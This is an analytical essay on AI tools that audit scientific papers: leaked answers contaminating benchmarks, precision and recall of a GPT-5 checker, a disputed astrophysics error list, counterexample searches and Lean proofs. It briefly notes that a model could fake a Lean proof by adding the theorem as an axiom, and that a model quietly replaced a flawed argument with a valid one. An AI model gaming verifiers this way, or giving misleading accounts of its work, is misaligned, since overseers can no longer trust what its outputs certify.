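If $c$ were 18%, the highest recognition rate in Thelwall's experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro's 55.2% on the SPOT proofs would correspond to a true recall of 45%, and PAT's 89.7% to 87%. If half of the answers had leaked, their true recall would be 10% and 79%. Leaked answers could therefore account for most of Gemini's score, but PAT must have found many errors by reading unless the leak was very large. Jayaram and colleagues describe no control for contamination. When PAT merges its reports, it uses Google search to check for invented papers and theorems, and this could turn up a withdrawal comment.

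Zhang and Abernethy think memorization is unlikely, since each document appears only a few times among an enormous number of others and the model then goes through further training. Experiments on mathematics and coding tests partly support them. In *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026), researchers mixed five copies of a test into a model's training data. The resulting score advantage faded as training continued, but returned after post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to do tasks, when it was mostly between 2 and 4 percentage points. Training directly on test questions has a larger effect. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), this training raised a small model's average score on six tests by 10.8 points.

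The closest measurements of contamination through web search come from medical exam questions. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that Google's Gemini Deep Research had visited pages with both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions. It scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can't have made much difference. Leaks matter more when an agent would not otherwise get the answer right. On the same exam, another agent came across the answer to a question 39 times. It had the right answer in 8% of these cases just before (counting no answer as wrong) and in 90% one step later.

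Models without web access have missed about half of the acknowledged errors in withdrawn papers, so leaked comments about those errors could turn many of the misses into hits.

Some testers look for contamination by comparing scores on older and newer material, as Rust and colleagues did with clinical trials. But *Test of Time* (2025) found that whether scores fall on material from after a model's training cut-off (the date of its latest training data) depends on how the questions are written. Scores did not fall systematically on questions that a language model had generated from papers. Finding no drop is therefore only weak evidence that a test is uncontaminated.

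### Defences and what they leave open

The simplest defence is to use papers newer than the model's training data, as Zubeldia and colleagues did for their planted errors in astrophysics and machine learning. This works only until the next model comes out. SPOT used only papers from 2024 onwards to exclude those GPT-4o could have been trained on, but a model from 2026 may have been trained on all 83 papers, the authors' admissions and SPOT's answer key.

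This defence also works much better for planted errors than for natural ones. A tester can plant an error in a paper published that morning, but can use a natural error only after somebody notices it and the authors admit it. That may take years, and by then the paper is likely to be in the training data of new models. Restricting the test to errors admitted in the last few weeks would leave few papers, and mostly errors that were quick to find.

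Another option is to keep the test private. This prevents models from training on the answer key, but it also prevents other researchers from checking whether the listed errors are really errors. Privacy helps little with natural errors, because models can still train on the public comments about withdrawn papers even if the list of those papers is secret. The tester must also send the papers to the companies whose models they are testing, unless the models can run on the tester's own computers.

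Litvak takes the opposite approach and accepts that publishing a benchmark "kills its utility", because anyone can replace it by finding ten new papers and planting new errors in them. The new errors won't be in the training data, although the original papers may be. But changing the errors makes it hard to track progress over time. If one year's auditor finds 70% of its errors and the next year's finds 85% of a different set, the second set may just have been easier. Testers can address this by also running the older auditor on the new errors, while it remains available.

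Testers can also block web access. Zhang and Abernethy gave their models no tools, to prevent web searches. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) switched off the network, stored memory and plugins when it tested AI auditors on altered research claims. Blocking access doesn't remove answers the model learned in training, and it stops the auditor from looking up cited papers to check citations. The score then measures a weaker auditor than the one a journal would use, though it might still be too high if the model remembers the answers.

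A partial block avoids some of this loss. In their test on AI-written proofs, Barkallah and colleagues allowed web search but banned GitHub and the website with the referee reports, then inspected the list of sites the agents had visited. It is hard to know which sites to ban, however. One agent that Wang and colleagues tested seemed to search mainly curated sources such as PubMed, a database of medical research, and it found none of the leaked exam answers. But on another test, whose questions came from PubMed articles, the same agent's leakage rate was 78%.

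A test could avoid most of these leaks by collecting audits before anyone has reported the errors. Auditors would review thousands of new preprints on the day they appear, and the testers would seal the reports. A few years later, the testers would compare the reports with the errors the authors had admitted by then. The answer key would still be incomplete, and the auditors would be out of date by the time they were scored, but the scores would show how well that generation of models had found natural errors that nobody had yet pointed out.

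## Two audits of published papers, in machine learning and astrophysics

Some researchers have already run AI auditors on the published literature without an answer key. Nature's *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reported in August that the agents were proving good at finding faults in decades-old papers and reference databases. Measuring the precision of such an audit requires experts to judge its findings.

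In December 2025, Federico Bianchi, James Zou and three colleagues published *To Err Is Human*, an audit of 2,500 machine learning papers, after checking a sample of its findings. In November 2026, Casey Handmer, a physicist by training who founded the fuel company Terraform Industries, announced 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. Outside experts began to check the list as his post spread on X.

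### A GPT-5 checker for machine learning papers

Bianchi and colleagues drew papers at random, spread evenly over the years, from two leading conferences, ICLR and NeurIPS, and from the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). They limited the checker to what they call objective mistakes, where there is a clear right or wrong answer, such as a miscalculation, an invalid step in a proof, or a table that contradicts the text. Their instructions ruled out comments on novelty, writing quality and the design of experiments. This limit makes findings much easier to verify, because experts can usually agree on whether a derivative is right, even when they disagree about whether an experiment was well designed.

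The checker first uses GPT-5 to read the paper and list mistakes. A second copy of GPT-5 rechecks each item, discards apparent false positives, and marks mistakes as potentially substantive if they could change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a typical reader. A smaller model sorts the mistakes into four categories, and GPT-5 suggests corrections. The process costs less than 50 cents per paper.

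| Venue | Papers | Mistakes flagged per paper | Papers with a flag marked substantive | Flags per paper, first and last years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1,600 | 4.49 | 23.8% | 4.1 (2018), 5.2 (2025) |
| NeurIPS | 500 | 4.68 | 30.8% | 3.8 (2021), 5.9 (2025) |
| TMLR | 400 | 5.28 | 36.0% | 5.0 (2022–23), 5.5 (2025) |

Across all three venues, the checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. Just over half were in mathematics or formulas. Most of the mistakes were minor. For example, one robotics paper gives the number of optimization steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. But in a paper on optimal control, a proof relied on a ratio between two probability distributions that does not exist, and this invalidated three of the paper's four main theoretical results.

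In another serious case, a human reviewer went further than the checker. A 2021 paper on graph neural networks, which are models that process networks of connected nodes, had a theorem that its method gives different outputs for different graphs. The checker objected to one step of the proof, a gap that someone might have been able to repair. The reviewer then found a counterexample, which showed that the theorem itself was false. The counterexample uses two graphs, each with two unconnected nodes. The nodes have the values 0 and 2 in one graph and 1 and 3 in the other. The theorem's conditions allow a layer that swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3. The method pools the values from before and after this layer, so it gets 0, 1, 2 and 3 for both graphs and cannot tell them apart.

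### How often the checker was right

To measure precision, Bianchi and colleagues randomly chose 60 papers from those with at least one flag marked substantive. They divided the papers among themselves and judged every finding. As mentioned earlier, they confirmed 263 of the 316 findings, a precision of 83.2%.

The false positives typically came from misreading. In one case, the software that converts PDFs to text dropped a square root, turning a correct rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ into $1/n$, and the checker reported the wrong rate as an error in the paper. Another paper carefully defined Z as a vector of probabilities, but the checker reported that Z was not one, probably because other papers use that letter for something else.

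The checker's ratings matched the human reviewers' less closely on which mistakes mattered. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker marked 76 as substantive and the reviewers marked 86, but only 62 were on both lists. The checker rated the other 24 of the reviewers' 86, more than a quarter, as minor. An editor who saved time by reading only the findings the checker marked as substantive would have missed them.

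The suggested corrections also need checking. For 240 confirmed mistakes, the checker suggested 207 corrections, of which 157 were right, so it correctly fixed about 65% of the mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues say in their abstract that it can propose correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identifies, but that figure excludes the mistakes for which it proposed nothing.

To measure recall, the team planted 90 mistakes in copies of five papers its members had co-written. Over three runs, the checker found 60% of the mistakes on average. It did best on mathematics, at 66.7%, and worst on cross-references, at 53.8%.

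### From flags to errors

An average of 4.66 flags per paper is a fact about the checker's output. Turning it into an estimate of how many mistakes the papers contain requires both precision and recall. Let $F$ be the average number of flags per paper, $N$ the average number of real mistakes, $P$ the precision and $R$ the recall. The real mistakes that the checker found are a share $P$ of the flags and also a share $R$ of all the mistakes, so $PF = RN$ and

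$$N = F\,\frac{P}{R}.$$

The number of flags is lower than the number of mistakes when recall is lower than precision, and higher when recall is higher. Correcting for the measured precision of 83.2% and recall of 60% gives about 6.5 mistakes per paper. Bianchi and colleagues therefore suggest that their count is conservative.

That would follow if the measured values held for all 2,500 papers, but they come from special samples. The recall figure is for planted mistakes, and natural ones may be harder to find. The precision figure is for papers with a flag marked substantive, which make up only about 27% of the total. Those in the sample averaged 5.3 flags each, so such papers probably account for about three in ten of all flags. Nobody checked the flags in the other papers, where precision could well be lower, since a paper with one serious mistake may have a careless author who made many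 others. The table shows how much the answer depends on these unknowns, using invented values of 50% and 30%.

| Real mistakes per paper | Recall 60% | Recall 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Precision 83% | 6.5 | 12.9 |
| Precision 50% | 3.9 | 7.8 |

The share of papers with a substantive mistake is even less certain. Suppose the checker flags 60% of the papers that have one. If it wrongly flags 10% of the others, the formula from the scan of the APE papers gives a true share of about 34%. If it wrongly flags 25%, the true share is about 6%. Bianchi and colleagues do not report how many of their 60 papers had a confirmed substantive mistake, and they checked no papers that hadn't been flagged for one. They advise caution about the exact counts of substantive mistakes because the human reviewers disagreed with one another about severity.

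Udell makes the same distinction about these results, warning that precision in a sample does not measure the prevalence of errors across 2,500 papers. Measuring prevalence, she says, requires a representative sample of papers and a more exhaustive audit to compare the tool with. She is just as careful about her own audits of 50 papers on mathematical optimization, in which AI agents produced 1,105 candidate findings, or about 22 per paper. Since authors and experts had yet to judge the findings, she said the audits did not establish precision, recall, the prevalence of errors or the quality of the journals. The number of findings per paper is nearly five times that for the machine learning papers, but her agents rerun experiments and inspect code, where there are many more things to find, so the difference does not show that optimization papers have that many more mistakes.

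The evidence for a rise over the years is stronger than the evidence for the totals. The same checker read all the papers, so if its precision and recall stayed the same from year to year, real mistakes rose in proportion to flags, however accurate the checker was. Longer appendices could have produced some of the increase, but Bianchi and colleagues found a rise even when they gave the checker only the first ten pages of each NeurIPS paper.

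However, the checker may have performed differently on newer papers. To explain the whole 55% rise at NeurIPS, the ratio of recall to precision would have had to rise by 55%, for example if precision fell from 90% to 75% while recall rose from 50% to 65%. Precision could have fallen if newer papers have denser notation that confuses the text conversion, and recall could have risen if they cover topics that GPT-5 knows better. But it would be something of a coincidence for both to change that much, so at least part of the rise is probably real. Experts could check whether precision changed much by judging a hundred or so flags from 2021 and another hundred from 2025.

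### The astrophysics audit

Handmer used Claude Opus 5.5, which is much newer than GPT-5 and found 96% to 99% of the planted errors in clinical trials. His audit therefore tests how a model with near-perfect benchmark scores does in an open review.

Durrett, a computer scientist who works with astronomers at the research institute CosmicAI, looked into where the audit's number came from. Handmer's post said that he had indexed about 150,000 papers, "audited 50,000 for issues" and found nearly 1,000 major errors. But for most papers the audit was only a superficial screen, which found very little wrong. Claude checked 50,269 papers for retractions, text shared with other papers, phrases typical of paper mills (businesses that sell fake research), leftover chatbot text, and notes such as "TODO" that authors had forgotten to delete.

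The 872 major errors came from a much closer examination of 659 papers, only 1.3% of those screened. These were the 200 most cited papers and another 459 that a later pass added. Claude reported an average of 1.3 major errors per paper it examined closely, but someone who read the post quickly might conclude that astrophysics has about one per 50 papers. The large number of papers screened makes the audit look more thorough than it was and astrophysics look far more reliable than the audit's findings imply.

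Even if every finding were correct, neither ratio would estimate how common errors are in astrophysics, because the most cited papers are not typical. Many people have used these papers and had the chance to notice mistakes, but the papers may also make bolder claims, which leave more to object to. Bianchi and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling at random.

The screen's clean result is easy to misread, because leftover chatbot text reveals only the most careless users of language models. *What Fraction of Astronomy Papers use LLMs?* (telescoper, 2026), a blog post by a journal editor, discusses a preprint which estimates that more than half of recent astronomy papers used language models, though very few declared it. The preprint bases its estimate on words that have become suspiciously common, and it has the same difficulty as the count of flags in machine learning. Converting the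 word count into a share of papers requires knowing how often astronomers would have used those words if language models had never been released. Nobody has been able to observe that since November 2022, so every such estimate depends on a statistical model.

### A dispute about galaxies and their metals

Durrett asked Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist at the University of Virginia, to help check whether the 872 errors were real. Torrey looked at a few findings about papers he knew.

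The first item on the list concerns a 2015 paper by Ma, Hopkins and colleagues about the mass-metallicity relation. Astronomers call every element heavier than helium a metal, and more massive galaxies tend to contain a larger proportion of metals. Early galaxies had a smaller proportion of metals than later ones of the same mass. Ma and colleagues simulated the formation of galaxies and reported that their results agreed with this observed change over time. According to the audit, the agreement "relies on mixing calibrations across redshift".

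Redshift measures how much the expansion of the universe has stretched a galaxy's light, and a higher redshift means that astronomers see the galaxy at an earlier time. A calibration is a formula that converts the brightness of certain colours in the galaxy's light into an amount of oxygen, which stands in for metals in general. One common calibration, known as PP04 after a 2004 paper by Pettini and Pagel, uses the ratio of a nitrogen line to a hydrogen line:

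$$12 + \log_{10}(\mathrm{O/H}) = 8.90 + 0.57\,\log_{10}\!\left(\frac{[\mathrm{N\,II}]}{\mathrm{H}\alpha}\right).$$

For a ratio of 0.1, this gives 8.33. Suppose another calibration gives 8.63 for the same galaxy. The scale is logarithmic, so the second figure means twice as much oxygen. If astronomers used one formula for nearby galaxies and the other for distant ones, they could see a doubling of oxygen over time that never happened. Because this danger is real, an objection about mixed calibrations sounds like something an expert would write.

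Torrey nevertheless rejected the finding. He thought the claim that the simulations match the observations was perhaps generous, but said it is not an error because the paper has evidence for it. He also found the audit's proposed correction barely readable and thought it put too much weight on the PP04 calibration. Specialists generally avoid relying on any single calibration because each has known uncertainties.

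Torrey's judgement is more persuasive because he had no obvious reason to protect the 2015 paper, having co-written another paper that criticizes its claim. That other paper also shows that astronomers were already debating how well the simulations fit the data. The audit presented one side of this debate as a newly discovered error. Bianchi's checker would probably not have flagged this, since its instructions excluded choices of method.

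### A dispute about exploding stars

The rebuttal also addresses the fourth item on the list, about a 2018 paper by Hopkins, Wetzel and colleagues on simulating supernovae. According to the audit, a "per-neighbour sub-grid boost breaks the claimed exact momentum conservation".

When a star explodes, it pushes gas outwards in all directions. Momentum has a direction, so the pushes on opposite sides cancel, and the total stays zero in the star's own frame. A simulation of a whole galaxy divides the gas into lumps that may be much heavier than the material the star ejects, so it cannot follow the hot bubble that expands after the explosion and gives the gas most of its final momentum. Programmers therefore add the missing momentum with a "sub-grid" recipe, which describes events too small for the simulation to resolve.

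The objection is easiest to follow in symbols. Suppose the simulation first gives each neighbouring lump $i$ a momentum $\mathbf{p}_i$, with the shares chosen so that they cancel, and then multiplies each one by a boost $b_i$:

$$\sum_i \mathbf{p}_i = 0, \qquad \text{but in general} \qquad \sum_i b_i\,\mathbf{p}_i \neq 0.$$

The boosted sum is still zero if every lump has the same boost. But if two lumps on opposite sides of the star have momenta of +1 and −1, and their boosts are 10 and 8, perhaps because the gas is denser on one side, the total is +2 and the simulation has failed to conserve momentum.

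This arithmetic is right, but it doesn't by itself show that the paper contains an error. The claim of exact conservation might refer only to the initial shares, or the method might remove the imbalance in a later step. Any remaining imbalance might be far too small to affect a simulated galaxy, which would make the claim slightly overstated but hardly a major error. Deciding between these possibilities means reading the paper's equations closely, and probably its code.

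Torrey also works on this subject, as one of 14 co-authors of *The Entangling of Supernova Feedback Impacts with Coarsening Simulation Resolution* (Zhang, Sales and colleagues, 2026). The study used two very detailed simulations of dwarf galaxies to find out what coarser ones miss. Some supernovae drive gas out of a galaxy, while others break up the dense clouds around them. Zhang and colleagues could tell these effects apart only when a simulation tracked gas in lumps of about 100 times the mass of the Sun or less. They conclude that widely used sub-grid recipes may need more detailed treatment. Specialists already know that such recipes are approximations, and they publish studies of when and how badly the recipes fail. An auditor that lists every approximation as an error could produce a very long list without telling them anything new.

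### The unknown precision of the 872 findings

Durrett concludes that many of the alleged errors were the AI's own. The examples support only the weaker conclusion that the list contains some bad findings, including the first one. They do not give a precision rate, because Torrey looked at only a few of the 872 findings and chose papers he knew. If two findings are wrong and nobody has judged the others, the precision could be anything from zero to 99.8%.

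A handful of successes is equally weak evidence that an AI auditor is reliable. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers in his own areas of mathematics. The AI reported a mistake in five of them, and he confirmed all five himself, including a faulty proof in a paper he had co-written. But an auditor whose reports are correct only 55% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all five right ($0.55^5 \approx 0.05$).

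His experience suggests that an AI auditor can be selective. It flagged perhaps one paper in ten, compared with 99.2% of papers in the machine learning audit. Pure mathematics papers may have fewer small slips than papers full of tables and experiments, or the models may have applied different standards for what to report.

Experts could estimate the precision of Handmer's list without reading all of it. If they judged a random sample of 100 findings and confirmed a share $\hat p$, the standard error would be about

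$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{100}},$$

which is at most five percentage points. The sample would be enough to distinguish a list that is 80% right from one that is 50% right. They would have to choose the findings by lot, because specialists who volunteer to look at the claims that annoy them most will find too many false ones. They should also record how serious each confirmed error is.

A correct finding can still give a poor picture of what is wrong with a paper. theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician who posts under that name, received a report with a counterexample to a lemma in a paper he had co-written. He suspects that the sender had used AI. The lemma was false, but the theorem it was meant to support did not need it. The report also missed a wrong description of a key definition earlier in the paper, which affected all the later results. It would count as a complete success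 if judged only on precision, but someone who relied on it would have left the more basic mistake in place.

### Who pays for a false finding

The two audits would have very different effects even if they had the same precision. Bianchi and colleagues paraphrased passages from the papers, identified the papers only by conference, year and topic, and replaced a dataset's name with "XYZ". A false positive in their audit slightly raises an average. Handmer's list puts each accusation next to the paper's title and its authors' names, so a false positive can damage the reputation of people who did nothing wrong.

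To defend themselves, those people must work out what the AI meant, reread a paper that may be ten years old, and write a reply that fewer people will see than saw the accusation. Some readers will also discount the reply because it comes from the authors. Outside experts lose time as well. Durrett complains that the audit ended up "spending human time fixing AI's errors, not the other way around".

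The person who publishes the list bears almost none of these costs, which gives them little reason to check it. Suppose it takes an expert $k$ hours to check a finding before publication, and a false finding costs other people a total of $h$ hours afterwards. With precision $P$, checking saves time overall if

$$(1-P)\,h > k.$$

At 83% precision and one hour per check, checking every finding is worthwhile if a false one wastes more than about six hours of other people's time. At 50% precision, the threshold falls to two hours. A public accusation can easily waste that much, because several readers may each check the same finding independently. But checking all 872 findings beforehand would take the publisher nearly 22 working weeks and save only other people's time, so a publisher who counts only their own time will always skip the check. The formula also leaves out the harm to reputations,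 which is a further reason to check first.

Researchers who criticize a paper in the ordinary way do most of this work themselves. In June 2026, two physicists argued in *Nature* that the universe is less uniform on very large scales than cosmologists had thought. Howlett (2026) reports in *Physicist says splashy new cosmology study made ‘elemental’ mistake* that the cosmologist Till Sawala suspected an error as soon as he heard the news, and that a preprint disputing the result appeared about two weeks later. Sawala could also have been wrong, but he was criticizing one paper under his own name, and a bad argument would have embarrassed him in front of his colleagues. Nobody can stake their reputation on 872 findings in many areas of astrophysics in the same way.

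There is still a case for publishing findings before experts have checked them all. Castillo-Ramirez says that mathematicians rarely correct published mistakes in public, and that the corrections often survive only by word of mouth. Authors may ignore a private email about an error, and other researchers may build on the result for years while the critic waits for a reply. A public list also lets many specialists check findings at once, each in their own area. These benefits are largest for serious findings that anyone can confirm quickly, such as a counterexample to a theorem, and much smaller for findings that only a few specialists can judge, such as the one about calibrations.

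As a compromise, Udell proposes letting authors add context or corrections before any finding from her audits of optimization papers circulates. The testers set in advance the threshold for reporting a finding, then judge whether the findings were correct and useful. She audited her own work first and got eight findings, five of them major.

If Handmer's audit had followed this procedure, each paper's authors would have had one or two findings to answer on average, about work they already knew. Instead, outsiders faced 872 findings. Some authors would have denied real errors, and some would not have replied. Experts would still have had to settle those cases, but they would have known from the authors' answers which findings were in dispute and why.

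## Searching for counterexamples to published theorems

Mathematics is the best case for unsupervised auditing, because a finding there can include its own proof. Many theorems state that every object of some kind has a certain property. A single object of that kind without the property, called a counterexample, refutes the theorem, whether a person or an AI found it. Anyone who understands the definitions can check a counterexample, but only specialists could judge the disputed findings in astrophysics. Castillo-Ramirez says checking one takes him a few minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks.

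A 2021 paper by Frankston, Kahn, Narayanan and Park in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, provides a small example. Keep each element of a finite set with probability $p$, independently of the others. For a collection $\mathcal F$ of subsets that still contains a subset after it gains elements, the threshold $p_c(\mathcal F)$ is the value of $p$ at which the random result has a 50% chance of being in $\mathcal F$. The theorem says that

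$$p_c(\mathcal F) \le K\, q_f(\mathcal F)\, \log \ell(\mathcal F),$$

where $K$ is a constant and $q_f(\mathcal F)$ is a simpler estimate of the threshold. The last term, $\ell(\mathcal F)$, is the size of the largest minimal set in $\mathcal F$, meaning a set that drops out of the collection if it loses any element.

The theorem fails when the set has two elements and $\mathcal F$ contains every nonempty subset. The random subset is then in $\mathcal F$ with probability $1-(1-p)^2$, which reaches 50% at about $p = 0.29$. The minimal sets have one element each, so $\ell(\mathcal F) = 1$ and its logarithm is 0. The theorem would therefore require 0.29 to be at most 0.

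The theorem needs the assumption that $\ell(\mathcal F)$ is at least 2. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) list this omission among several slips they call "essentially all trivial". The counterexample is clearly valid, but it hardly matters to anyone who uses the theorem.

### The MathArena study

In October 2026, five researchers published such a search through MathArena, which evaluates language models on mathematics. GPT-6.1 Sol extracted the main theorems of arXiv papers and looked for explicit counterexamples to them. Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich, one of the five, describes the study in Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026). Each counterexample was then verified and graded for severity, but Gehrunger does not say whether people or a model did this. He writes that "the model reported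 major errors", so the results are best read as the model's findings, not as errors that mathematicians have confirmed.

| Most serious finding | January 2025 to July 2026 | August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 234 papers (36%) | 83 papers (61%) |
| Edge: the intent is clear but the wording has a gap | 183 (28%) | 30 (22%) |
| Minor: an error with a simple repair | 200 (30%) | 22 (16%) |
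| Major: a central claim needs reworking | 39 (6%) | 2 (1.5%) |
| Total | 656 | 137 |

In the earlier group, nearly two thirds of the papers had a counterexample, but fewer than one in ten of those counterexamples pointed to a major error. The severity grade therefore matters a great deal, and unlike the counterexample, it comes without a proof. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open-source language models, also introduces a test of how well models find problems in mathematics papers. It reports that models tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos, since both can involve only a couple of symbols. An editor could safely accept a checked counterexample from an AI but would still need a mathematician to judge whether the paper's main results hold.

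### Why the rate fell

If the rate of major errors had stayed at 6%, the chance of finding two or fewer in 137 papers would have been about 1%. The drop is therefore unlikely to be luck, but two papers are too few to estimate the new rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anything from 0.2% to 5%. The rise in papers with no counterexample, from 36% to 61%, is based on many more papers and is much too large to be luck.

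Gehrunger thinks that some authors had probably already run an AI check and fixed the errors it found. Many colleagues have told him privately that they do this. He also suggests that a model may have more trouble finding errors in arguments that AI helped write. In the later period, over a quarter of arXiv papers acknowledged AI use, which is consistent with either explanation.

The grades fit slightly better with the idea that authors ran checks. The share of papers graded major fell by three quarters, the share graded minor by about half, and the share graded edge by only about a fifth. An author who learns that a central theorem is false has to do something about it, but may well leave a gap in wording that won't confuse any reader. There is also reason to doubt the other explanation, because a persuasive but faulty argument could easily mislead an auditor that reads the proof, whereas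 a search for counterexamples tests the theorem's statement. A visibly weak step may still help the search by showing where the theorem is likely to fail.

Neither explanation accounts for the whole change if only about a quarter of authors used AI. Even if a quarter of the papers had lost all their counterexamples and the rest had stayed the same, 48% of papers would still have had one, but only 39% did. Perhaps many authors used AI without acknowledging it, or the later sample had a different mix of subjects. Testers could distinguish between some of these possibilities by planting similar errors in theorems from both periods. If GPT-6.1 Sol found them equally often, the later papers probably contain fewer errors of the kind it can find.

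### When authors and journals use the same tool

Checking papers before posting them is good for mathematics, but it makes the next check less informative. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 papers are flawed, and that a tool finds 80 of the flawed papers, raises no false alarms, and gives the same answer every time. At first, a clean report from this tool is informative because it lowers the chance that a paper is flawed from 10% to 2.2% (20 of the 920 papers it clears).

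Now suppose that every author runs the tool before submitting and correctly fixes what it finds. When a journal runs the same tool, it finds no errors, although 20 papers, or 2%, are still flawed. The editor knew before the check that 2% of the papers were flawed, so the clean reports give the editor no new information.

The effect builds up gradually as more authors run the tool.

| Authors who run the tool first | Flawed papers submitted | Found by the journal | Missed | Journal's recall |
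|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 20 | 80% |
| Half | 60 | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| 90% | 28 | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| All | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0% |

If a share $s$ of authors run the tool and it finds a share $r$ of the original errors, the journal's recall is

$$\frac{r(1-s)}{1-rs}.$$

A benchmark would not reveal this decline. If testers planted 100 errors like the original ones in the 1,000 corrected papers, the tool would again find 80 of them. The journal would be relying on a recall of 80% when the tool would find none of the real errors left in the papers. The effect resembles overfitting to an error taxonomy, except that it arises because the papers have been corrected to pass the audit, not because the auditor has been tuned to the test.

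It also means that a fall in reported errors can exaggerate the improvement. Suppose that authors' checks explain the whole fall in major errors in the MathArena study, and that GPT-6.1 Sol originally found half of the major errors. Then about 11.9% of the earlier papers had a major error, and authors' fixes lowered the rate by 4.5 percentage points, to 7.4% of the later papers. The real rate would have fallen by less than two fifths, although the reported rate fell by three quarters.

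Gehrunger advises authors to run an AI check before they post a paper, and Castillo-Ramirez suggests that journals offer one at submission and have referees examine any concrete objection. The journal check would still catch flawed papers whose authors had skipped their own check or ignored its result. To find the remaining 20 papers, a journal would need an auditor that can detect the errors the first tool misses.

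### When the search finds nothing

Even without any checks by authors, a failed search for a counterexample is weak evidence that a theorem is true. In 1769, Leonhard Euler conjectured, among other things, that four positive fifth powers can never add up to another fifth power. Nobody found a counterexample until 1966, when Lander and Parkin used a computer to discover that

$$27^5 + 84^5 + 110^5 + 133^5 = 144^5.$$

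Anyone with a calculator can confirm this in a minute. After nearly two centuries of failing to find a counterexample, mathematicians knew only that one was hard to find.

Some errors have no counterexample, because a faulty proof can reach a true conclusion. The faulty proof in Castillo-Ramirez's own paper misdescribed some mathematical objects, but the theorem still seemed to hold, according to the AI that flagged it. A search like MathArena's would have found no error in that paper if all its theorems are true.

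Whether a single counterexample can refute a theorem also depends on the theorem's form. Suppose a paper claims there is some constant $C$ for which $f(n) \le Cn$ at every $n$, without giving a value for $C$. No single $n$ refutes this, since a larger $C$ might cover it. A critic would have to prove that $f(n)/n$ is unbounded. Similarly, one example cannot refute a claim that an object of some kind exists.

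*From Euler to Today* (2025), an automated study from a year before MathArena's, searched tens of thousands of arXiv papers for errors and constructed counterexamples to some of their claims. As validation, it cites errors that the system found in its author's own papers. An author is well placed to judge such findings, but confirming them cannot show which errors the system missed.

### What a proof in Lean settles

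Showing that a theorem is true requires a proof, which a computer can now check step by step. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians write such proofs in Lean, a programming language. Its core program, the kernel, checks that the stated theorem follows from the definitions and axioms.

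This arrangement suits AI well because nobody needs to trust whoever wrote the proof. A model can try thousands of bad ideas without supervision, and the kernel rejects any proof with an invalid step. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists further conditions, including that the code compiles without errors, that this process checks the main theorem, and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms. Without the last condition, a model could add the theorem as an axiom and "prove" it in one line.

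Formal proofs used to take far too much work for routine audits. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. Then AI began to translate papers into Lean. In *Autoformalization is now very easy*, Armstrong (2026) reports that formalizing a 145-page paper he had co-written took about 36 hours. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) writes that more than a dozen mathematicians in one research community have verified their papers this way, and that about ten hours of classes taught him enough to check the results with confidence.

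Castillo-Ramirez still thinks formalizing every paper is slow and expensive. He and Armstrong could both be right, because the difficulty varies widely between fields. Browning and colleagues rated 207 recent *Annals* papers by how hard it would be to state the main theorem in Lean, without its proof. Lean's main library already contained every definition needed for 40 papers, while for 30 others, supplying the definitions would be a major research project.

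### Whether Lean proved the right theorem

A formal proof settles the truth of the formal statement, assuming that Lean itself works correctly. Lean's documentation says that the check is meaningful only if the formal statement corresponds to its intended meaning. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, illustrates the difficulty with a plausible version of Fermat's Last Theorem. It says that for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$,

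$$a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean would never accept a proof of it, which would at least alert people to the mistake. Making a statement too weak is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required $n$ to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would be true because no such $n$ exists, and Lean would accept a very short proof.

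Experts make mistakes in formal statements too. Browning and colleagues wrote the main theorems of 50 *Annals* papers in Lean by hand over ten months and reviewed each one in depth. They then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol check the statements, and the models found mistakes in 11 of the 50, as well as missing assumptions in seven of the papers. People reviewed the findings and fixed the problems before releasing the statements, and nobody has found another misstatement since. This is a good example of supervised AI auditing, and it shows that formal statements need checking even when experts write them.

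Reading a theorem's formal statement can be a large job. Axiom, a company that builds AI for mathematics, announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose original proof runs to more than ten thousand pages. About 5,600 lines of AI-generated definitions determine what the formal theorem means, and Xena had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. The proof is still strong evidence that the definitions are correct, because a random mistake in them would probably have made the theorem false and therefore impossible to prove.

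A correct Lean proof can also accompany a paper whose written proof is wrong. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a bad proof that the polynomial $p(x) = x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The proof incorrectly factored $p(x)$ as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which equals −1 at $x = 0$, while $p(0)$ is 1. When they asked the model to write the argument in Lean, it used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and produced a valid proof. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted this proof could wrongly conclude that the original argument was sound.

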